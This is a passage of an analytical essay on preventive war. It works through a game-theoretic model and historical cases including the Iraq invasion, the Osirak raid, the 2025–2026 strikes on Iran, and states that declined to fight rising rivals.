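A defender that sees no weapons programme can then no longer assume that none exists. War is worthwhile if the defender thinks the probability of a hidden programme is above 20 per cent, because that probability multiplied by 10 is then greater than 2. But neither side can follow a predictable policy. If the rival always armed, the defender would always attack, which would make arming pointless. But if the rival never armed, the defender would never attack, so the rival could safely start arming.

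In equilibrium, the rival arms 25 per cent of the time. If the defender sees no programme, the probability that the rival has armed falls to 20 per cent. War and peace are then equally good for the defender, and it attacks two-thirds of the time. Four out of five wars that the defender starts without having seen a programme are against a rival that does not have one.

Both sides in the example know the odds and the losses a war would bring, and both reason correctly. They fight because of a commitment problem, since the rival cannot prove that it will not arm in secret.

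### Does Iraq fit the model?

*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) argues that the invasion was based on a misjudged weapons programme. American leaders expected to beat Iraq easily, as they had in 1991. An Iraqi nuclear weapon would have made it far more dangerous to fight Saddam or remove him. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then made officials trust their intelligence less and worry more that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists.

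The model also helps explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could do great damage to America's allies with its conventional forces, so a war there would have been much more destructive. The United States was already unlikely to attack it, so a North Korean bomb would also have made less difference.

In his reply to Debs and Monteiro, the political scientist David Lake questioned whether there was much uncertainty in Washington, writing that everyone in the administration was convinced Iraq was developing weapons. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not sure Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. The estimate partly supports them, because the agencies had only moderate confidence in their nuclear forecast and one agency rejected it.

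The return of UN inspectors in November 2002 is harder for the model to explain. Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, reports that the inspectors made more than 700 visits to over 500 sites by March 2003. Debs and Monteiro call the results ambiguous. That is fair for chemical and biological weapons, because Iraq had not accounted for its old stocks. But the nuclear inspectors found no plausible sign of a revived programme, and the large shift in power would have come from a nuclear weapon.

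Suppose a government had thought in the autumn that there was a 50 per cent chance that Iraq had a nuclear programme, and that inspectors would find one 80 per cent of the time if it existed. After the inspectors found nothing, the government should have lowered its estimate to about 17 per cent. In this example, that would be too low to justify war unless the terrorist attacks had doubled the harm that leaders expected from an Iraqi bomb, in which case a 10 per cent chance would be enough.

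A rational government could therefore still have invaded in March 2003, but it should have been less eager to do so than in the previous autumn. Butt argues that the Bush administration instead became more eager. Debs and Monteiro explain its persistence by the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States had to treat even very unlikely disasters as if they were certain. For a search that found nothing to lower a 50 per cent suspicion below 1 per cent, inspectors would have to be able to find about 99 of every 100 hidden programmes. Nobody could guarantee that in a country the size of Iraq, so under this rule inspections could hardly have prevented the war.

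### Why Iraq could not prove it had disarmed

Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons. In 1991 its leaders decided not to declare their biological programme to the UN and ordered officials to erase the evidence. When Iraq later needed to prove that the weapons were gone, it lacked much of the evidence to do so.

Even the survey group could not account for all 157 bombs that Iraq said it had filled with biological agents. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of them, but the remains of up to 25 might still be undiscovered. Saddam could hardly have used documents to account for bombs that investigators could not trace even while American troops controlled the country.

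Saddam's government had also lied too often for people to believe it. After his son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq admitted that it had hidden missiles from inspectors but said it had destroyed them by late 1991. The claim that it had destroyed them was probably true, but the UN could not check it, and the admission made inspectors more suspicious.

Lake thinks Saddam could have done much more to remove doubts about his weapons but preferred to keep them alive. The possibility that Iraq had chemical weapons made it more frightening to Iran and to Iraqis who might rebel. But Saddam also wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, so he had to convince it that he had disarmed. Debs and Monteiro object that he had been addressing these audiences for over a decade without being invaded. His ambiguity therefore does not explain why the war came in 2003, though it helps explain why the Americans'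 information was so poor.

By 2003 Iraq was giving inspectors more access. A senior nuclear inspector told Butt that Iraqi officials were "very, very cooperative" and offered to show sites the same day or the next, but the historian Melvyn Leffler says that Saddam never cooperated fully. They may be describing different kinds of cooperation, since Iraq let inspectors into buildings but the weapons declaration it gave the UN in December 2002 mostly repeated old information.

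Saddam may also have thought he could survive without giving way. According to Debs and Monteiro, he hoped that France or Russia would prevent an invasion, or that heavy casualties would turn the American public against it. These hopes were mistaken, but they make his behaviour less puzzling.

### Would Saddam have rebuilt the weapons?

Some supporters of the war argued that the agencies misjudged Iraq's programmes in 2002 but were right about the future, because sanctions were collapsing and Saddam would have resumed the programmes once they were gone. The survey group's findings partly support this. Saddam wanted to recreate his ability to make weapons of mass destruction, and several senior Iraqis assumed that he would restart the nuclear programme after sanctions ended.

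Sanctions had weakened. Iraq earned about $11 billion outside the UN's controls between the early 1990s and 2003, mostly through trade agreements with other governments. The survey group thought that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice. Iraq had also kept many of its nuclear scientists in state jobs, and in the late 1990s it raised their pay so they would stay.

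But Saddam had no written plan for rebuilding the weapons and no separate staff to prepare one. The survey group thought he meant to concentrate on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, mainly because he feared Iran. Iraq could probably have made large amounts of mustard gas within three to six months, but it had chemical weapons in 1991 and still lost the Gulf War.

A nuclear weapon would have taken much longer. Butt cites a secret British assessment from February 2002 that estimated Iraq would need at least five years after escaping sanctions to build a nuclear device, and two more to fit it to a missile. If sanctions had ended in 2003, Iraq would have had a usable warhead in 2010 at the earliest. The United States could have used some of that time to see whether a programme had started, although its record of detecting Iraqi programmes was poor.

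The evidence about Saddam's intentions comes largely from interviews with imprisoned officials, some of whom feared prosecution. The survey group checked their accounts against captured documents, but these could not confirm any plan that was never written down. Saddam's wish to rebuild the weapons programme seems well established. It is much less clear whether he would have risked a nuclear programme, and whether the United States would have failed to stop it.

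### Was fear of the weapons the real motive?

*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides scholars into two schools. The security school thinks the Bush administration invaded mainly to protect the United States from Iraq's weapons and its supposed links with terrorists. The hegemony school thinks the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, the administration may have used the window of vulnerability as a pretext.

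Butt belongs to the second school. He argues that after September 11 the United States wanted to frighten potential challengers by defeating an enemy, and that Afghanistan was too weak to serve. Saddam could not have avoided war through concessions, because only a military victory would have had that effect.

Butt's best evidence is that the American administration showed little interest in finding out whether the weapons existed. It did not itself ask for the 2002 estimate. American and British intelligence gave the inspectors little help. Between December 2002 and March 2003 the administration rejected several offers that Iraq made through intermediaries, including one to let thousands of American troops or FBI agents search the country. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told a commander that "we cannot accept surrender".

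Some of this evidence has other explanations. Saddam had broken promises before, so officials could have dismissed his last offers as a trick. Paul Wolfowitz later said that the government had settled on weapons as "the one issue that everyone could agree on", which shows that it had several reasons for war, but not that the fear of weapons was false. Butt himself accepts that this motive is difficult to rule out.

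Leffler's *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) is the fullest case for the security school. He interviewed many former officials, checked their accounts against the available documents, and concluded that fear, hubris and confidence in American power drove them. In his view, Bush decided on war only in early 2003, after trying to make Saddam disarm or leave by threatening to invade. As evidence, Leffler cites Bush's agreement with the British prime minister, Tony Blair, in the summer of 2002 that there would be no war if Saddam complied. Duelfer, who led the survey group that found no weapons, praises the book in *Book Review* as a correction to a popular but mistaken story about the war.

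Other reviewers doubted that the officials had told Leffler the truth. In *Roundtable Review 15-6* (Costigliola, Casler and colleagues, 2023), the historian Richard Immerman wrote that the book came uncomfortably close to the history policymakers would want. James Lebovic asked why a government so afraid of Iraq's weapons had worried so little that Iraq would use them against the invading army, and why it gave so little priority to securing them afterwards. This is a good objection, because officials who expected to find stockpiles should have hurried to reach them before terrorists did. Leffler describes a badly managed administration, which could explain some of the neglect.

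In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis examined why the intelligence agencies were wrong. He thought nobody could responsibly have concluded from what Western governments knew that Iraq's programmes had ended. Butt criticises him for assuming that the government's fear was real. Both can be partly right, since a government can use an agency's honest mistake to win support for a war it already wants.

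Sources also disagree about whether the government influenced the agencies. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements, and the analysts it interviewed all denied it. Butt, however, quotes a senior CIA official who said that staff were "shot down in flames" when they argued that Iraq had no weapons. The agencies had suspected Iraq since well before Bush took office, so pressure cannot explain the whole error, but it might explain why doubts had so little effect in 2002.

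The two schools disagree less than they appear to. Leffler writes that officials feared Iraq would one day "check the exercise of American power in the region". Lake (2010) had similarly suggested that the underlying dispute was over whether Iraq or the United States would dominate the Persian Gulf. A government that wanted to preserve American dominance would have had good reason to fear an Iraqi bomb. It would have worried mainly about a closing window of opportunity, since a nuclear Iraq would have been much harder to threaten or overthrow.

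The fear was probably genuine, but officials did not act as if the war depended on whether the fear was justified. A more accurate estimate would have made it harder to win support in Congress and abroad, but it might not have changed Bush's mind.

### The five judgements

The Bush administration was wrong about the trend in 2002. Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme, and its ability to do so had been declining for a decade. The administration may have been right that Saddam would try again if sanctions ended.

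The Bush administration's fears about the consequences of Iraqi weapons went beyond what the intelligence agencies had told it. The agencies had low confidence in their ability to judge whether Saddam would share weapons with al-Qaeda. They thought he was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being, because an attack would give the Americans a stronger reason for war, but would probably try to attack American territory if he thought his government was about to fall. On that assessment, an invasion was likely to increase the danger of the attack it was meant to prevent. Saddam had authorised the use of biological weapons before the 1991 war, apparently in case his rule was threatened, but the Americans stopped short of Baghdad and he did not use them. A nuclear Iraq could still have intimidated its neighbours, so coercion was a more realistic danger than an unprovoked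 attack.

Saddam wanted weapons of mass destruction mainly because of Iran, so the United States did not create most of the danger, and a friendlier American policy would not have removed his reasons for having them. American policy did weaken his incentive to disarm openly because, as Leffler points out, the Bush administration never made clear whether it wanted him to disarm or give up power.

Continuing inspections was a workable alternative to invasion in March 2003. The UN had just banned one of Iraq's new missile types, and Iraq was destroying those missiles when the inspectors left. The security expert Jim Walsh said in The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* that inspections had worked as well as anyone could have wanted. Saddam had let the inspectors back only because he faced an invasion, and the United States could not keep a large army in the Gulf indefinitely.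 But even a year's delay would have cost far less than the war and given the inspectors time to reduce the uncertainty further.

The administration's most damaging mistake was misjudging what war would achieve. The invasion quickly removed Saddam and any chance that he would rebuild his weapons, but nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the years of fighting that followed. Lake argues that officials considered only what it would take to overthrow Saddam and ignored what it would take to govern Iraq afterwards. According to Leffler, Bush never asked his advisers whether invading was a good idea. In the example based on Debs and Monteiro's model, if the defender's losses from war had been 12 instead of 2, the defender would have been better off at peace even if it had been certain that its rival was building the weapon.

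## Do strikes on a nuclear programme close the window?

Bombing a nuclear programme is a much smaller operation than an invasion, but it leaves the rival's government in power, along with most of its scientists and its reasons for wanting a bomb. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that would probably not have led to a weapon, and Iraq then started a secret programme that nearly did. American estimates imply that the strikes on Iran in June 2025 delayed its programme by less than a year, and inspectors have since been unable to find out what Iran still has.

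### What the Osirak reactor could have produced

Iraq first hoped to make a bomb from plutonium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. In the mid-1970s it asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor with few neutrons to spare for making plutonium. Saddam Hussein still called the purchase the first step towards "an Arab atomic weapon".

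*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter 2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium Iraq could have made at the Osiraq reactor. The last column is based on an advanced bomb containing 5 kg of plutonium, and a cruder one would have needed more.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
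| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough material for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

Iraq would have found it very hard to evade the monitoring. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, planned to visit every two to four weeks. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying it.

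Iraq could instead have tried to make a bomb from the fuel, since France had delivered about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1980. American files described by Daragahi (2021), in *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor*, show that the French had secretly planned for this by irradiating the uranium before shipping it, to make it useless for weapons. Iraq tried and failed to use the fuel shortly before the 1991 war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*.

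Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, thought the danger was much closer. When he proposed the attack to his security cabinet in October 1980, his deputy and the head of military intelligence both questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb. Begin answered that there would be no other Holocaust in this century, and nobody dared oppose him. When American officials asked for specific intelligence about weapons work at Osirak, Israel gave them only vague worst-case scenarios.

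Begin was right that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons. In private meetings between 1978 and 1981, Saddam repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed them to confront Israel. But Begin mistakenly thought that this reactor could soon provide them. French management was due to end in 1989, so the safeguards might have weakened later, but Israel would have had years to watch for that.

### What Iraq did after the attack

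In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on interviews with Iraqi scientists and concluded that the strike on the Osirak reactor "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". She described Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized".

Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011) quotes an earlier article in which she wrote that, before June 1981, Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget devoted to acquiring nuclear weapons. In September, three months after the attack, it set up a secret programme with all three and a clear mandate from Saddam.

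Reiter found similar changes. Saddam brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and Jafar eventually ran the programme. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are uncertain because former colleagues and inspectors have challenged the honesty of Khidhir Hamza, the scientist who supplied much of the detail about the programme.

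The evidence that Iraq became more secretive is firmer. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq accepted inspections, arguing that it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them". Inspectors went on confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq built new facilities elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse these facilities.

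Scientists who had worked under international safeguards had some reason to play down what they did before 1981, and Reiter thinks it is an exaggeration to say that the weapons programme began only after the raid. But in August 1981, before any of the memoirs appeared, the State Department's intelligence bureau had already judged that the raid, though a temporary setback, might have "heightened Iraq's interest" in a nuclear weapon.

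### Did the strike still buy time?

Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter considers the best of its kind, argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which it found too difficult. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was a harder and slower route. The Israeli analyst Ephraim Kam, quoted by Israel National News, said that without the strike Iraq would probably have had a weapon before it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

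Reiter objects that Tamsett put the reactor's output at 25 kg of plutonium a year, about three times even Israel's estimate. Iraq had also not finished designing a weapon by 1991. It still had to perfect the explosives that compress the core and the device that starts the chain reaction, both of which a plutonium bomb would also have needed. Iraq would therefore probably have had no weapon in 1991 even if Israel had left the reactor alone. This argument is more convincing than Kam's view, which holds only if the reactor would have worked as well as Israel feared and inspectors would have missed it.

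By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) thinks Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. The war that followed damaged the programme, and inspectors dismantled what was left. Any time Israel gained by its 1981 strike was useful mainly because Saddam later started a war and lost it, which Begin could not have counted on.

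Delay alone is a poor measure of success, because a strike can also make the rival more determined. For example, a strike might make a bomb impossible for two years but then raise the rival's annual chance of acquiring one from 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

| Years after the strike | Chance of a bomb without a strike | Chance of a bomb with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% |
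| 4 | 19% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 57% |

The strike lowers the risk for three years and raises it from about the fourth year on. If the strike had not made the rival more determined, the risk after ten years would have been 34 per cent, and the strike would have helped even in the long run. The attacker therefore has to estimate how the rival will react as well as the damage to the rival's buildings, or have a plan for using the time it gains.

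### What the agencies thought Iran was doing

Iran's programme in 2025 was much more advanced than Iraq's had ever been. Iran could enrich its own uranium and already had a stock enriched close to weapons grade.

CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that the American and Israeli governments both thought Iran could quickly turn this stock into material for a bomb. American intelligence expected that step to take one or two weeks, and thought Iran would then need at least three months to assemble a weapon it could deliver. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. The estimates differed partly because they were for different kinds of weapon.

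Both estimates described how long Iran would need once it decided to build a weapon. The Americans did not think it was building one, although by February 2025 the United States and Israel had apparently detected Iranian scientists exploring a faster and cruder design. Israeli officials were more alarmed. According to INSS's *What Can We Learn from Israel’s Attack on Iran*, they saw Iran speeding up its enrichment and weapons research while taking less notice of threats.

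Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and a ceasefire soon followed.

### How much delay did the strikes gain?

Within days of the strikes, NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reported that American intelligence estimated the setback at "a few months". The White House called the estimate "flat-out wrong" and said the strikes had destroyed a key site.

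Later estimates were somewhat more favourable to the White House. According to Middle East Eye (2026), American agencies thought before the attack that Iran would need three to six months to produce a bomb, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year. The strikes therefore gained three to nine months rather than a full year, because Iran would have needed some of that time anyway.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and President Trump said one of his reasons was to prevent an Iranian bomb. In May, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that two months of fighting had not changed the estimate. Most of the strikes had hit conventional military targets, although Israel had bombed several important nuclear sites.

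In the summer of 2025, the agencies estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, and the estimate was unchanged in May 2026. If they had thought Iran started straight after the first strikes, they would have expected it to be nearly finished by then. The estimate must therefore be the time Iran would need once it started. The agencies assumed that it had not started, and they could have been wrong about that.

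The White House continued to say that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities (JNS, 2026). Even if that is true of the enrichment plants, Iran may still have the uranium it enriched there. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the IAEA's last estimate of the stock as 440.9 kg, on the day Israel attacked. With further processing, that could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Most of the enrichment is already done, so Iran would not need to rebuild all its plants to finish it. Slattery and colleagues' report suggests that Iran's enemies would have to destroy or remove the stock to delay the programme much further.

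### What inspectors could not check

The IAEA had verified Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium before the strikes, but it can no longer say how much is left, in what form, or where. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported in November that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating, but that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. In the previous quarter, the inspectors had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

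The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran cited its security and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran has an obvious motive for hiding a weapons programme, but a government whose sites have been attacked twice might also fear that inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose the next targets.

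On 7 December 2026, Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) quoted Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, as saying that Iran would rebuild its damaged installations with its own expertise. Press TV is a state broadcaster, so this is good evidence of Iran's public position but poor evidence of how quickly it can rebuild. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike a site called Pickaxe Mountain.

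Some Western officials think the strikes have made matters worse. In June 2026, The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported that these officials considered Iran more likely to pursue a bomb in secret than before the first attack. Their judgement about the risk does not mean they had found a new weapons programme.

### Iraq and Iran compared

| Measure | Iraq after 1981 | Iran after June 2025 |
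|---|---|---|
| Was the earlier timeline accurate? | No, Israel's was much too short | Unknown |
| How much delay did the attack gain? | Probably little, since the reactor was unlikely to yield a bomb | Three to nine months by American estimates, which nobody can check at the sites |
| Did the target become more determined? | Yes | Unknown |
| Did it become more secretive? | Yes | Yes |

Mossad's estimate of 15 days and the Americans' estimate of three months may both have been accurate, but neither was tested because Iran never publicly tried to build a weapon. Israel had better evidence of Iran's ability to build one in 2025 than it had of Iraq's in 1981. But American agencies doubted that Iran was using that ability, and because Israel attacked, we cannot know what Iran would have done if left alone.

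The true delay depends on how much uranium survived and whether Iran has secret working centrifuges. If it has both, the delay could be shorter than the American estimate, but it could be much longer if the uranium is buried beyond recovery.

Whether Iran has become more determined is the hardest thing to establish. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer argued that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the targeted programme is. A state that has barely begun may find it too expensive to start again. The Arms Control Association says this of Syria, which lacked the expertise to replace the reactor Israel bombed in 2007. But Braut-Hegghammer warned that a state such as Iran, which could already make bomb material but whose leaders had not agreed to build a weapon, might respond by building one sooner.

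Iran's conduct since 2025 is consistent with her warning but does not confirm it. Keeping out inspectors is weak evidence of a bomb programme, as American analysts learned after mistaking Iraq's concealment for proof in 2002. Iran's leaders may have decided to build a weapon, or they may be keeping the surviving uranium to bargain with. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported in July that American analysts did not expect further strikes to soften Iran's terms.

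INSS had hoped Israel would use its military campaign to reach a diplomatic settlement that denied Iran a weapon for many years. But in December 2026, Eslami said that Iran's supreme leader had not authorised talks. A year and a half had passed since the first strikes, longer than any delay the American estimates imply.

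## What happened to declining states that did not fight?

Most of the best-known declining states that kept the peace never had to fight the rival they feared, and their concessions usually did them far less harm than a war would have. Britain and France in the 1930s are the major exception. Historians can see what a rising state did with its strength only when nobody started a preventive war.

### The United States after 1945

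The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one months or even years earlier than most forecasters had expected. In June 1950 the Americans still had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets, while Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights. That September the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

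Planners in Washington worried most about 1954. Between February and April 1950, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. The team warned that by mid-1954 the Soviet Union could have about 200 atomic bombs, enough to seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack. They considered a preventive war but rejected it, partly on moral grounds and partly because they doubted that bombing would make the Soviet Union surrender. A committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded in 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

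The United States chose to arm rather than attack the Soviet Union. After the Korean War began, its defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954. Few declining states could have done this, but the American economy was more than twice the size of the Soviet one.

In September 1953, a few weeks after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent readiness might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether, in that case, the country's duty to future generations might require it to start the war at the best moment it could choose. Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that such thinking was surprisingly widespread in these years. The asset in the title was the American nuclear lead, which officials knew would lose its value. But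 by the end of 1954, Eisenhower's government had formally ruled out preventive war.

NSC-68 forecast the size of the Soviet nuclear stockpile fairly accurately. Later estimates put it at about 150 bombs in 1954 and 200 a year later, although few Soviet aircraft could have carried them to America and back. The Soviet Union did not attack, but it tried to use its new strength. From 1958 Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, and in 1962 he put missiles in Cuba. The troops stayed, and he withdrew the missiles in return for an American pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

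Van Evera argues that nuclear weapons make most states less likely to fight, because each major nuclear power could still annihilate its attacker after an all-out surprise attack. The United States could therefore lose its lead without becoming easy to conquer. But the Cuban missile crisis might have ended in nuclear war, and we can infer little about how likely that was from the fact that it didn't.

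### China's bomb

The United States faced a smaller version of the same choice in the early 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to show that President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. He expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s onward. In January 1963 his adviser McGeorge Bundy told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable".

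In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. The list included propaganda, sabotage, a blockade, air attacks, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, thought open force was unrealistic because China might sign the treaty under pressure and then break it. The chiefs thought Soviet help would improve the chances of success. But when an American envoy raised the subject in Moscow that July, Khrushchev showed no interest and said a nuclear China would become "more restrained".

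Taiwan was keener. In September Chiang Kai-shek's son proposed a commando raid. Kennedy, who had already lost a small invasion force at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down.

No senior official had yet seen a thorough study of what a Chinese bomb would change when Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished one in October 1963. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his conclusion that "present policies require no change". Johnson expected China's leaders to keep their few weapons to deter an attack, because the United States could devastate China and China would have no comparable way to hit back. He thought the United States would go on facing small border wars and Chinese support for revolutionaries. He was more worried that the bomb would impress China's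 neighbours and that they would drift away from their American alliances.

In April 1964 Johnson examined the case for a strike. Its main attraction was that India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. But he estimated that it would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt it underground behind stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) notes that such attacks usually do the attacker heavy political damage, especially when other countries do not consider the threat serious. The United States would have had particular trouble persuading its allies that the threat was serious, because it had been telling them that a Chinese bomb would not matter much.

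American intelligence was also looking at the wrong plant. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they mistakenly believed was at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou. Johnson wrote that the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to complete, but it had made its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium three months earlier. A raid on Baotou alone, which Johnson thought a team from Taiwan might manage, would have left China's supply of bomb material untouched.

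On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation, and the president approved. China tested one a month later. The title of The Diplomat's article overstates the role of Robert Johnson's study in this restraint. Burr and Richelson point out that the president was running for re-election as the candidate of peace, wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and had no Soviet support. Bundy had favoured action against the Chinese programme and thought the State Department's papers understated the danger.

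The calm forecasts were much more accurate than Kennedy's. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and did not set out to conquer its neighbours. But it was not always cautious. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island, and the Soviet Union then threatened China's nuclear sites. The fear that the bomb would spread was partly justified, as India tested a nuclear device in 1974, though Japan never did.

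George Rathjens, an American arms control official, had objected that Robert Johnson underrated even a small Chinese force, because the United States would suffer far more than China would from losing two or three of its largest cities. This was a reasonable long-run worry, but China did not have missiles that could reach most of the United States until about 1980. By then the two countries were working together against the Soviet Union, which would have been harder to arrange if the Americans had bombed China in 1964.

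### Britain gives way to the United States

Levy cites the shift in power from Britain to the United States at the end of the nineteenth century as one that did not lead to war. The American economy had overtaken Britain's in the 1870s. In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that Britain accept arbitration of a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain agreed. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British judge on a tribunal sided with the Americans against Canada over the Alaskan border. The Royal Navy also withdrew most of its ships from American waters.

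Britain was strengthening its rival and giving up any chance of defending Canada. Yet the United States never attacked Canada, and it fought on Britain's side in both world wars. It did eventually use its strength to coerce Britain in 1956, when it refused to support the pound until British troops withdrew from Egypt, which Britain and France had joined Israel in attacking. This humiliation came sixty years after the Venezuelan crisis and did Britain far less harm than a war with the United States would have.

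By 1895 Britain had little choice but to avoid war with the United States. It could hardly have won a land war in North America against a country with far more people, and it had more dangerous rivals in Europe. Its best opportunity had been during the American Civil War, when the cabinet considered a diplomatic intervention that would have helped the Confederacy but decided against it. Britain's later restraint is therefore better evidence of how a state can decline safely than of whether it should pass up a war it could win.

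Another possible explanation is that both countries were democracies. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller (1992) argued that no democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger. Declining democracies accommodated the challenger, found allies or armed themselves, depending partly on how the challenger was governed. Authoritarian leaders usually preferred war, but Napoleon III stood aside in 1866 while Prussia defeated Austria.

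Levy thinks the claim about democracies is too strong, but finds it plausible that they are less inclined to preventive war. One reason, unrelated to how accurately they judge decline, is that an elected leader who starts a war suffers the political damage at once, while the damage from waiting may fall on a successor. Democracies may therefore keep the peace even when a dispassionate assessment would favour fighting.

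### Britain and France wait for Germany

In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, which Germany had agreed to keep demilitarised. Germany had overtaken Britain and France in military spending only the year before, and France could probably have driven the troops out, but neither Britain nor France used force. Four years later Germany conquered France in six weeks.

Waiting looked more sensible at the time. Levy and Norrin Ripsman found in 2007 that British leaders saw Germany's rise coming but expected its lead to be temporary, so they wanted to buy time until their own rearmament caught up. The Americans of 1950 also thought they were dangerously weak for the moment but would soon be stronger.

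The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, adds that British leaders doubted whether a war would solve anything, because they expected even a victory to bring an unstable peace that few people would regard as legitimate. France had already used force in 1923, occupying the Ruhr to collect reparations, and had gained little lasting security. British leaders also feared that a preventive war would divide the public. Schweller quotes the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, who later said that nothing would have lost him the 1935 election more surely than calling for rearmament against Germany.

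The British correctly judged that they could catch up with Germany, but they wrongly expected Hitler to let them. He went to war in 1939 partly because his lead was coming to an end. Buying time works badly against a rival that wants a war and can also see its lead shrinking.

A war in 1936 would almost certainly have been easier to win than the one that began in 1939, but it might not have removed the danger. If Hitler had survived the defeat, or another nationalist had replaced him, Germany might have rearmed again with a stronger grievance. But the Second World War killed tens of millions of people, so even a moderate chance of avoiding it would have justified a considerable risk. This is the strongest case for preventive war in the twentieth century, and it rests mainly on what Hitler wanted. If a less aggressive German government had rearmed at the same speed, Britain's decision to wait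 might now look wise.

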